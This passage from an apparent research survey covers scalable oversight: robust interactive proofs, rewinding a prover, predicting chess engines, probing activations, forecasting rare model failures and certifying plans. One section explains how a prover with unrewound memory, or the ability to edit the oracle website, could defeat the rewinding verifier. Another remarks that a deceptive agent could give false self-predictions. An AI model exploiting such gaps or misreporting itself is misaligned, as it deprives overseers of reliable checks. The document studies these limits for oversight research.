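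For example, an AI system writes a contract with a million clauses, one of which a lawyer would reject, and claims that the lawyer would approve them all. The system can answer every question exactly as it would if the claim were true. A verifier who asks the lawyer about 1,000 random clauses has a one in a thousand chance of finding the bad one. If the system instead claims that the lawyer would reject some clause, it can prove this by naming the clause. An overseer with only one system can therefore confirm its report of a problem with little work, but not its report that there are no problems.

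### Claims that survive some wrong answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, avoid the impossibility result by considering only $\varepsilon$-robust computations, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. People make mistakes, so an output that depends on all of their answers being right isn't very meaningful.

The definition also has to cover computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers, so that one wrong answer near the start can change every question that follows. Later answers don't count as wrong if they are correct for the new questions, but the output must still be the same as it would have been without the early error.

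To support a false output, the prover has to falsify more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers. The chance that $t$ random checks all miss the false ones is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, 132 checks reduce this chance to less than one in a million, whether the computation involves ten thousand questions or ten billion. But the verifier also has to ensure that the prover fixes its answers before seeing which ones the verifier will check, and that the output follows from those answers.

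In one protocol, the prover does this by sending a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of its whole list of questions and answers. It proves that a list with this hash leads to the claimed output, and then reveals $2/\varepsilon$ randomly chosen entries. The verifier does very little work, but is protected only against provers that can't break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give protocols without cryptography. In these, the verifier's work includes a term of $\varepsilon \ell D$, where $\ell$ is the number of oracle questions and $D$ is the number of layers. With a million questions, 50 layers and an $\varepsilon$ of 10%, this term is five million, so the verifier saves human judgement but not computation.

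One oracle question is enough if the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial. Anyone can extend a database to such a polynomial, but someone trustworthy then has to evaluate it at a random point. Nobody knows how to write human judgement as a low-degree polynomial.

### Rewinding the prover to a saved state

Cryptographers usually assume that the prover runs on someone else's computer. But an overseer who runs the AI system on their own machine can save its state, ask a question, then restore that state and ask a different one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to check robust computations without a second system or any cryptography.

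The prover first runs the computation and records the answer to every oracle question. With those answers filled in, the rest of the computation is an ordinary circuit, and the prover also records the value of each gate. If the claimed output is false but the circuit correctly produces it from the recorded answers, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of those answers must be wrong.

A single wrong gate among millions would be hard to find by sampling, so the prover next encodes the record with an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. For example, a code can represent the pair (2, 3) by the line $X + 2$, which equals 2 at $X = 0$ and 3 at $X = 1$. The encoding lists the line's values modulo 101 at each $X$ from 0 to 100, and the encoding of any other pair differs from it in at least 100 of those 101 places. By reading a few places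 and running a version of the sum-check, the verifier can confirm that the prover's string is close to the encoding of a record in which every gate is right and the output is the one claimed.

The verifier then picks about $1.8/\varepsilon$ of the oracle questions at random, or 18 if $\varepsilon$ is 10%. With the prover's help, it recovers each question and its recorded answer from the encoding, puts the question to the oracle and compares the answers. If more than 10% of the recorded answers are wrong, all 18 checks pass with probability at most 1/6. Including other ways of cheating, the total chance that the verifier is fooled is at most 1/3, and repeating the proof makes it as small as needed.

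The encoded record is too long for the verifier to read, so the prover keeps it and the verifier requests symbols at individual positions. A dishonest prover that remembered earlier requests could invent each symbol to fit its previous replies. To prevent this, the verifier saves the prover's state once the prover has fixed the record, and restores that state before each request. Each reply can then depend only on the position requested. Even if the prover lies, its replies all come from one fixed string, which the verifier can test.

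The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the original computation. After reading the circuit once, the verifier needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus $1/\varepsilon$. The guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. Blockchains instead use hash functions to prevent the prover from changing its record, but Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should rely on unproved cryptographic assumptions while AI systems are calling them into question. They cite the AI-written proofs against the Exponential Time Hypothesis and an October 2026 preprint that presents a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Much of the cryptography on the internet assumes that this problem is hard. The algorithm depends on those proofs being correct.

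### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a classifier that receives only six pixels of a handwritten digit, like the judge in the first debate experiment. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and reports whether most of its answers match a proposed digit. They ran it on 50 images, with less than a one in $2^{40}$ chance of accepting a false result. The table gives median results.

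| Questions in the computation | Questions the verifier asks | Time to run the computation directly | Verifier's time, as a multiple | Prover's time, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{8}$ (256) | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| $2^{16}$ (65,536) | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46 | 117 |
| $2^{22}$ (4.2 million) | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.17 | 61 |
| $2^{26}$ (67 million) | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 | 59 |

The verifier asks nearly the same number of questions at every size, because $\varepsilon$ stays near 30%. It becomes faster than the direct computation at about seven million questions, and at the largest size it takes about an eighth as long. This comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage, because the classifier's answers came from a stored table and took almost no time to look up. A person answering one question a minute would need 46 days without a break to answer 65,536 questions, but only a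 little over an hour to answer 76.

But the honest prover needs all 65,536 answers. If the answers come from a person, the prover has to predict them. The published protocol rejects after a single mismatch, so a prover that predicted 99% of the answers correctly would pass 76 checks less than half the time. The overseer could allow a few mismatches, because a false result would require about 30% of the answers to be wrong.

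The test also didn't need a prover, because the verifier could have estimated the majority by querying the classifier on about 76 random sets of pixels. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the protocol is useful when a computation processes the classifier's answers further or uses them to choose later queries. They also picked images for which the result was robust, so the experiment doesn't show how common robustness is.

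A second experiment used Flock, an existing system whose proofs involve no oracle, and replaced its cryptography with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain comes from a lower security requirement, because a prover that the overseer questions directly gets one attempt per run, whereas an attacker can try to forge a Flock proof in private as often as it likes.

### Memory that the overseer fails to rewind

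The guarantee fails if the prover has any storage that the overseer doesn't restore. A prover that can write to a file or message another copy of itself could record each request and make its later replies consistent with the earlier ones. It could even use a clock to estimate roughly how many requests came before. The saved state must also include the source of the prover's random choices.

A language model's weights don't normally change while it answers, so rewinding one mostly means restoring its text and temporary data. Guan and colleagues treat this as taking no work, although each restoration copies the state and the protocol needs one before every request. Agents with access to email, shared files and the web are much harder to rewind. If the oracle is a website that the agent can edit, the spot checks are also unreliable, because they would confirm whatever the agent had written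 there.

### Which claims about plans are robust

A plan with one fatal step is not robust, because the prover can make it look safe by falsifying a single answer. If a person would call 999 of the plan's 1,000 steps safe and one fatal, the overseer would have to ask about nearly every step to be confident of finding the fatal one.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against honest mistakes, but not against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. If 101 people judge each of the 1,000 steps, the prover needs to falsify only 51 of the 101,000 answers (0.05%), all about the deadly step. Finding one of them with probability 5/6 takes about 3,500 random checks. Asking one person about all 1,000 steps would be better. Redundancy in the plan itself, such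 as spare robots, is more useful.

However, robustness matters only for the oracle's answers. If a formal model specifies what makes a step fatal, as STRIPS does with the rule against putting a disk on a smaller one, the ordinary circuit tests the step, and a single wrong gate there makes the proof fail. An overseer can therefore put the dangers it can define into the formal model and leave questions where a few wrong answers do no harm to human judgement.

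Claims about averages can be robust to falsified judgements if the overseer leaves a margin by asking for a higher success rate than it needs. Suppose people judge recordings of 100,000 simulated runs of a policy, and the overseer wants at least 90% of the runs to be successful. If the overseer asks for proof that 97% are, a policy below 90% can pass only if the prover falsifies more than 7% of the judgements, which a few dozen checks will probably reveal. If the claim is instead that the policy fails less than once in a million runs, the margin can be only about one in a million, so the overseer needs millions of checks, as it would if it sampled the runs without a prover.

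Searches guided by human judgement are often fragile. If a planner asks a person at each of 20 forks which branch looks better, one wrong answer at the first fork can lead to a different plan. The claim that a plan is the best is also fragile when another plan is nearly as good, but the weaker claim that the plan is within 5% of the best may not be fragile.

Barnes and Christiano made a similar distinction for debate. They expected that debaters could verify an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws. They believed that no such argument exists for many important decisions. If they are right, proofs from a single system will not cover those decisions either.

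Interactive proofs also require the overseer to know which computation it wants to check. If that computation is the planner's neural network, the proof shows only that the network produced the plan. To learn whether the plan is safe, the overseer needs a program that tests for safety, perhaps with human judgement as an oracle. It can then ask for a proof of that program's result. Chen and colleagues leave open whether similar protocols could work for tasks that the overseer doesn't know how to describe as a computation.

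## Experiments on predicting planners without repeating their search

The copying argument and the theorem on compact policies do not show how often a predictor can be right when it uses less computation than the planner. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in chess, where anyone can run a strong planner on any position and compare its move with a prediction.

### Imitating a chess engine

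Stockfish, the strongest chess program the public can download, chooses moves by searching through continuations. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to choose moves without searching. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, they gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the player's chance of winning, which produced 15.3 billion labelled moves. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, takes a position and one legal move and predicts the player's chance of winning. To play, it evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction.

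The network therefore predicts outcomes and compares them to predict actions. The beginner who looked up how Deep Blue would fare after each legal move used the same method. The network chose Stockfish's move in 69.4% of about 62,000 positions from another month's games, though about 15% of those positions, mostly from early in the game, had also appeared in training.

| Player | Same move as Stockfish | Puzzles solved | Rating in a tournament of programs |
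|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 64.2% | 85.5% | 2007 |
| Network, 136 million parameters | 68.5% | 92.1% | 2224 |
| Network, 270 million parameters | 69.4% | 93.5% | 2299 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 100% | 99.1% | 2706 |

A rating gap of 407 points means the network would score about 9% against Stockfish. When the two choose different moves, the network's move is sometimes just as good and sometimes loses the game. Chess masters who reviewed the network's games found that most of its losses to other programs each came from a single tactical blunder. A predictor can therefore be right about most moves and still be a much weaker player, which is consistent with the copying argument.

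The network's rating was 2895, in the grandmaster range, against people in games where each side has only a few minutes. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that the same network's rating is about 600 points lower against programs, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

Some of the network's failures come from information missing from its input and training labels, not from a lack of computing power. The input is only the current position, which doesn't show whether that position has already occurred twice, in which case a third time would allow a draw. The labels give every forced win a value of 100%, so they don't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five, and the network may switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this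 second problem by calling Stockfish whenever the network's top five moves all seemed certain to win, so their "searchless" player still sometimes relied on the planner.

### What the training labels cost

The largest network takes 57 milliseconds on average to choose a move, while Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds when it spends 50 milliseconds on each legal move. Generating the 15.3 billion labels, at 50 milliseconds each, took the equivalent of about 24 years of running Stockfish on one machine.

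The formula $C/(s-c)$ implies that the overseer would have to predict about 520 million moves to make up for the time spent labelling the training positions. This is close to the number of training positions, because labelling each one takes as long as running the search once. The figure excludes the training itself, for which Ruoss and colleagues used 128 specialised AI chips.

An overseer can avoid most of this computation if the planner has left a record of its decisions. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on games that the program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. Leela combines a neural network with a tree search, and in these games it examined about 600 positions before each move. The new network learned to predict how much of the search had gone to each possible move. It has 191 million parameters and needs to run only once per turn, instead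 of once for each legal move.

This network reached a rating of 2374 with 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move. The network that Ruoss and colleagues built reached 2299 with 427 billion, 56 times as many. An estimate of $m$, the copying argument's minimum computation for playing at a given level, can therefore fall this much in two years. Neither network plays as well as the search it imitates, so neither shows that $m$ is this low for Stockfish or for Leela with its search.

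Monroe and colleagues also trained networks to predict the moves of people with a given rating. The best network predicted 57.1% of moves correctly on about 884,000 positions from fast games, excluding the opening moves and moves made under severe time pressure. People were no easier to predict than Stockfish, even though they play much worse. A network with 5 million parameters reached 55.4%, so making it 16 times larger added less than two percentage points. One likely reason is that two people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and the predictor can't work out which of them is playing, however much computation it uses.

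### Longer plans and unfamiliar positions

These networks are much more accurate on some positions than on others, which their overall accuracy does not show. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Leela network on positions where the player can force checkmate in a fixed number of moves. They counted a position as solved only if every move the network chose kept the forced mate.

| Moves to checkmate | Positions solved | Estimated chance of finding the first move |
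|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The network fails more often on longer mates partly because it has more moves to get wrong, but its first move also becomes less reliable as the search it replaces gets deeper. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If that position is about as hard as a typical mate in four, dividing the solve rate for mates in five (58.0%) by the rate for mates in four (77.2%) gives the chance of finding the first move, about 75%. The last column repeats this calculation for each length. The network does a fixed amount of computation per move, so the theorem on compact policies would lead one to expect this decline. The theorem doesn't prove it for a 64-square board, however, because it covers families of problems that grow without limit.

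An overseer who can accept a short list of likely moves does better than one who needs a single prediction. The correct move was the network's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

Training on hard positions can make a predictor worse on other positions. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of the network only on puzzle solutions, which raised its accuracy on 100,000 test puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%. But its rating fell by about 258 points, and it scored 22% in a thousand games against the original. Copies trained by self-play improved less on puzzles, to at most 94.9%, but the best of them gained about 17 rating points. A test made up only of critical positions, such as these puzzles, would have ranked the puzzle-trained copy above the best self-play copy, even though it was the weaker player.

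In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a chess network on positions unlike any in its training data. They trained the network, which has 270 million parameters, on Stockfish's best moves, after removing positions that can arise only when a pawn has been promoted to another piece (fewer than 1% of the total). The network agreed with Stockfish 56% of the time on ordinary positions, 30% on positions with an extra piece, such as a third queen, and 23% on starting positions with the back-row pieces shuffled. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it agreed only 2% of the time, although 90% of its moves were still legal.

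Part of this decline occurs because many positions have several good moves, so a player can differ from Stockfish without making a mistake. On puzzles with one clearly best move, agreement fell only from 70.5% to 67.7% when the position was of a kind removed from training.

Full games give a better measure of the loss. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth when the starting positions were shuffled. On Lichess, where it also played people, its rating was about the same in both forms of chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people rely on familiar patterns too, so shuffling hurts both sides. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network lost about 500 rating points against other programs when the starting positions were shuffled. Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position, so an overseer who used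 a network like these to predict its moves would get the least reliable predictions in unfamiliar positions that Stockfish still handles well.

### Reading a plan from a network's activations

An overseer with access to the planner's network can look for the plan inside it instead of training an imitator. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with an earlier Leela network, run without its tree search. The network has 15 layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, for every square of the board.

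They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved but a smaller one did not. Each puzzle has one best line, which includes at least a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up. They then trained a probe, a simple program that takes the network's activations as input, to predict the follow-up before any move was played. It was right 92% of the time.

A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Jenner and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations would change the move. They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network chose a different move. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced the activations of a single square with those from the altered version. When they did this at layer 10 for the square where the follow-up move would land, the log odds of the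 correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. On average, that effect would lower a 50% probability only to 37%.

A smaller intervention also worked. The network uses about 1.5 million numbers to control how information passes between squares. In over 10% of the puzzles, setting to zero the single number that links the follow-up's destination to the first move's was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

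These results show that the network sometimes looks ahead, but the 92% applies only to puzzles that it solves and that have one best line. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the square where the first piece landed, usually by capturing it, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the remaining cases. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines at once, but this varied greatly between positions.

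Even a correct reading of the plan can lead to a wrong prediction. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In the puzzles it failed, the winning line was still present in the activations and still affected the output. An overseer relying on a probe would have predicted a sacrifice followed by a win, but the network made a quiet move instead.

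Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe moves. When they pushed the activations away from concepts such as king safety, the network played the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the newer Leela network into thousands of features, each responding to a particular pattern on the board. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. By switching features off one at a time, they traced the mistake to features that put too much weight on one pawn's defensive role. Such an explanation might help an overseer predict similar mistakes, but a single feature is unreliable as a warning. One that responds to checkmate threats by the opposing queen was active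 for only 10% of them, and a third of its activations were false alarms.

Game-playing agents can also learn to plan without a built-in planning method. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. Their probes predicted from its activations where it would go and which way it would push the boxes. When they changed these activations, the agent's behaviour changed to match the altered plan. The agent also played better with extra computing time before acting, and its method resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from their targets at the same time.

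In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found similar evidence in a language model, one of the company's Claude models. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, its activations represented a possible rhyme word before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word or inserted another, the model usually wrote a different line that led to a new ending.

Reading activations saves little of the planner's computation, because the overseer has to run the network, or most of it, to produce them. But it can show the overseer a later move before the planner makes it. It can also save computation when the network guides a long search, as in Leela, because the overseer runs the network once instead of the 600 times that Leela runs it before a move. However, the search is meant to improve on the network's initial evaluation, so the plan in the activations is least useful when the search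 changes that evaluation the most.

A developer could instead build a planner that outputs its plan. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess network that outputs its move along with a prediction of the next few moves by both players. An overseer can check the predicted moves with an ordinary chess program, but the network is not constrained to follow them on later turns.

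Many language models write out much of their search as text before they answer. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the lines of play that models considered during a tournament. Models that searched more won more often. When the researchers raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from medium to high without changing its weights, it searched more and won more games. An overseer can therefore partly predict the outcome from the size of the search, but a larger search gives the overseer more to read, and the text may omit some of the computation that produced the move.

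### Forecasting success without running the agent

An overseer who only wants to know whether an agent will succeed can ignore its moves and look at its record, or at the records of similar models. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, it used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power to forecast GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems. The test was of a familiar kind, and the forecast did not show which new problems the model would fail.

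*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, presents a method for predicting whether an AI system will succeed at an individual task. The method rates each task on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science it demands. According to *Scales++* (2025), which reuses most of these scales, the language model GPT-4o gives the ratings, from 0 to 5, by following a written guide for each scale. Another rating measures how hard the correct answer is to guess. A program called an assessor then learns from the AI system's past results which combinations of demands the system can handle, and estimates the system's chance of success on a new task. Zhou and colleagues report that the assessor predicts well on both familiar and new tasks and benchmarks.

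Rating a task takes about the same effort whether the agent would work on it for a minute or a week, so rating saves more effort on longer tasks. But the assessor can't be right about every task. A perfect planner succeeds exactly when a plan exists, so predicting its success on every STRIPS problem is PSPACE-complete. Two logic puzzles that differ in a single clause can have the same ratings on all 18 scales, even though only one has a solution. The assessor can learn how often an agent solves puzzles of that kind, which is enough to decide what work to give the agent but not to decide whether a particular plan will work.

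### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

An average success rate helps little with rare failures, and the rule of three gives the number of trials an overseer needs to rule them out by sampling. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues get more information from each trial. They estimate the probability that a query will lead to the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did, and call this the query's elicitation probability. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, the overseer can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives each word, even when the text is far too unlikely to appear in samples.

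They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries, and extend the trend. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a probability of $e^{-32}$, and the riskiest of 1,000 has $e^{-16}$, about one in nine million. Someone who tried each of those 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But if the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase, it will be $-8$ for 10,000 queries, $-4$ for 100,000 and $-2$ for a million, so the riskiest of a million queries would produce the behaviour about 14% of the time.

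This method comes closer to a worst-case forecast than the others do, but it forecasts only the worst of many queries drawn from the same source as the test. The trend does not apply to kinds of queries that the test left out, like the snow that the delivery robot never encountered. It also does not cover a user who deliberately searches for a query that breaks the model and may quickly find one that random sampling would almost never produce.

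### Asking a model to predict itself

The agent might predict its own behaviour better than anyone else can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues asked language models what they would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether their answer to a prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained one model to answer such questions about itself and a second model to answer them about the first, using records of the first model's actual behaviour.

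The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. When the researchers changed that behaviour with further training, the first model's predictions changed to match. This suggests that it was using information about itself that wasn't in the records. These results held for simple properties of short answers, but self-prediction failed on more complex tasks and on kinds of question unlike those in training, the cases where an overseer of a capable planner would most want a forecast.

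When the behaviour is a single short answer, asking a model to predict it takes about as much computation as running the model on the prompt, so the overseer saves nothing. Self-prediction would be more useful if an agent about to spend hours on a task could predict the outcome in a few words. But the agent can't work out the result of a long search while giving a short answer unless it has a shortcut, and some computations have none. The prediction also comes from the system the overseer is trying to check, so a deceptive agent could give a false one, and the overseer might find out only by letting it act.

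## Experiments on weak checkers of strong planners

Once the planner hands over its plan, the overseer can check it instead of predicting it. Researchers routinely check STRIPS plans with VAL, an exact checker that Richard Howey and Derek Long introduced in 2003. But VAL can't confirm a planner's claim that no plan exists or that its plan is optimal. Even checking that a given plan is the shortest is coNP-complete. The planner has to write a certificate for either claim, and researchers have measured what that takes.

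### Certificates that no plan exists

Suppose a robot has to get into a locked room and the only key is inside. The planner reports that the task is impossible. To support this, it can describe the set of all states in which the robot is outside the room and the key is inside. The starting state belongs to the set and no goal state does. No action leads out of the set, since the robot needs the key to get in and has to be in the room to pick it up. If sixty other facts describe the rest of the building, the set contains more than a billion billion states, but its description is still one line.

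Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, call a set $S$ with these three properties an inductive certificate. Every unsolvable task has one, because the set of all states the agent can reach has the three properties. The difficulty is describing the set compactly, for which they use formats such as binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no tests. A checker can test the three properties in time polynomial in the size of the certificate, though the certificate may be huge.

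The researchers extended Fast Downward, a widely used planner, to produce certificates and ran it on 702 unsolvable tasks. It recognised hopeless states using either $h^{\max}$, which ignores that actions can make facts false, or merge-and-shrink, which works on a simplified copy of the problem. The planner had 30 minutes per task and the checker had four hours per certificate.

| Method | Tasks solved without certificates | Tasks solved with certificates | Certificates confirmed |
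|---|---|---|---|
| $h^{\max}$ | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

The checker had eight times as long as the planner, but it failed on 10% of the $h^{\max}$ certificates and 19% of the others, mostly because it ran out of time. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the certificate.

Certificate size depends heavily on the format. A later format, which lets the planner combine several smaller arguments, shrank one certificate from 19.2 gigabytes to 60 kilobytes. The checker for this format rejected another planner's certificates in two groups of tasks. That planner's program used a stronger method than its published description, so the certificates left out some of the facts the method relied on.

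### Certificates that no cheaper plan exists

A certificate of optimality also has to keep track of cost. The robot on the seven-by-seven grid, for example, needs 12 moves to get from (0,0) to B at (6,6). Let $c$ be the number of moves so far and $d$ the distance still to go, counted in rows and columns. Then

$$c + d \ge 12$$

holds at the start, where $c$ is 0 and $d$ is 12. Each move adds 1 to $c$ and lowers $d$ by at most 1, so the inequality stays true. At B, $d$ is 0, so the robot must have made at least 12 moves. The overseer doesn't have to look at a single route.

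Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, turn this kind of argument into a general format. A planner whose plan costs $B$ describes a set of state-cost pairs and supplies proofs that the set contains the starting state at cost 0, that no action within the cost limit leads out of the set, and that the set contains no goal state at a cost below $B$. The proofs use pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities such as $x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 \ge 2$ over variables that are 0 or 1. An existing program, VeriPB, can check them.

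Most problems are less tidy than the grid, so the planner usually has to build the set from its search. Dold and colleagues show how to do this for A*, the standard search method for finding lowest-cost plans. A* explores states in order of their cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. The certificate contains an entry for every state A* explored, a proof step for every action available there, and the reasoning behind the estimates for states it left unexplored. For the two kinds of estimate they analyse, writing the certificate multiplies the running time by at most a constant. But the certificate grows with the search, so an overseer who checks it goes back over much of the planner's work.

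The constant can be large. A* took about ten times as long on average when it wrote certificates in an earlier format that also recorded the search. Using $h^{\max}$ as its estimate, it solved 793 benchmark tasks within half an hour without certificates and 652 with them. The checker confirmed 558 of the 652 within four hours each.

Outside planning, checking a proof of optimality often takes longer than finding the solution. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) tests a solver that satisfies as many clauses of a formula as possible. Writing a proof added 19% to the median solving time, but the checker, VeriPB, then took 43 times as long as the solver. For the solver in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), writing the proof added 11% and checking took 5.9 times as long as solving. Neither team tried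 to speed up the checker, so these ratios may fall. The 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean solvers allowed an hour for solving, five hours for checking and 100 gigabytes for a proof.

With a certificate, the overseer doesn't have to trust any planner, which is useful even when the software is well tested. In the hitting-set experiments, the commercial solver Gurobi wrongly reported optimality nine times, on four problems. An overseer who only wants to save computation would do better to run a planner it trusts.

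The overseer still has to trust the checker and the theory behind it. Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, gives a computer-checked proof that a valid certificate in Dold and colleagues' format guarantees its stated lower bound. According to the archive entry, *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, AI models wrote the formal proofs, and Claude Fable 5 did everything after the main theorem with little human guidance. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) goes further, presenting a checker whose program itself has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It handles tasks in which actions take time and can overlap.

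### Language models as checkers of plans

Many plans have no STRIPS description, so the overseer can't run VAL on them and may ask a language model instead. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, using problems where an exact checker could grade the model's verdicts. They tested GPT-4, then the leading model, on 100 problems each from Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks; Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and facts; and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

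GPT-4 proposed a solution, a checker commented on it, and GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In one variant the checker was GPT-4 itself, and in another it was an exact program that pointed out the first error. In a third, GPT-4 received no comments and made up to 25 attempts, stopping if the exact program accepted one.

| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 as checker | Exact checker with comments | Exact checker, 25 attempts |
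|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |

GPT-4's checking made the results worse on three of the four problems, mainly because it rejected correct answers. In Mystery Blocksworld it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans. Its verdicts there were right 79.6% of the time, barely better than the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting every plan. On graph colouring it scored 72.4%, below the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting everything, even though a few lines of code can check a colouring by looking at each edge once.

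Even an exact checker can't help with a problem that the planner never gets right. In 25 attempts at each Blocksworld problem, GPT-4 produced at least one correct plan for 72% of the problems. That share would have been close to 100% if every attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, but some problems were much harder for GPT-4 than others.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results with models from October 2024, which were only slightly newer. They prompted each model to check every action's preconditions and then write down the new state, as VAL does. With up to ten rounds of checking and no outside help, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68% to 89.5%,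 but Gemma 2, a much smaller model, did not improve. When Gemini checked each plan five times and took a majority vote, it did almost as well as with an exact checker. On the harder of two delivery-planning tests, though, self-checking raised Gemini's success rate only from 18.9% to 32.8%.

The model can also translate the plan into a formal language for an exact program to check. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), this method reached the right verdict on 95.9% of plans with GPT-5, compared with about 52% with GPT-4o. But some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully matching the original plan, so the program's result was correct for the translation but not necessarily for the plan. *RPX* (2026) has a similar limit. It checks whether an AI agent has correctly rewritten an optimisation problem, but someone still has to confirm that the original formulation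 matched what people asked for in words.

Models have more trouble recognising that a task is impossible. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of them impossible, and compared every action with a hidden formal description. They tested six ways of prompting and three agent designs in 1,800 runs. The models recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks but almost never called a solvable task impossible.

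The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model wrote a complete plan, but no setup solved more than 40% when the model acted step by step. The step-by-step agents could have written a complete plan first and followed it, so their lower scores came from how they chose to act. They mostly acted without looking at the current state, and a single illegal action ended the run. Adding a second model as a critic did not help. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025, so these figures probably understate what the best current models can do.

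### Measuring the gap

In 2024 Yuda Song and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much better a model is at checking than at generating. Suppose a share $J$ of a model's answers is correct. The model then scores its own answers and keeps the ones it rates highly. If a share $J'$ of the kept answers is correct, the generation-verification gap is $J' - J$. Dividing the gap by $1 - J$ gives the share of the possible improvement that checking achieves.

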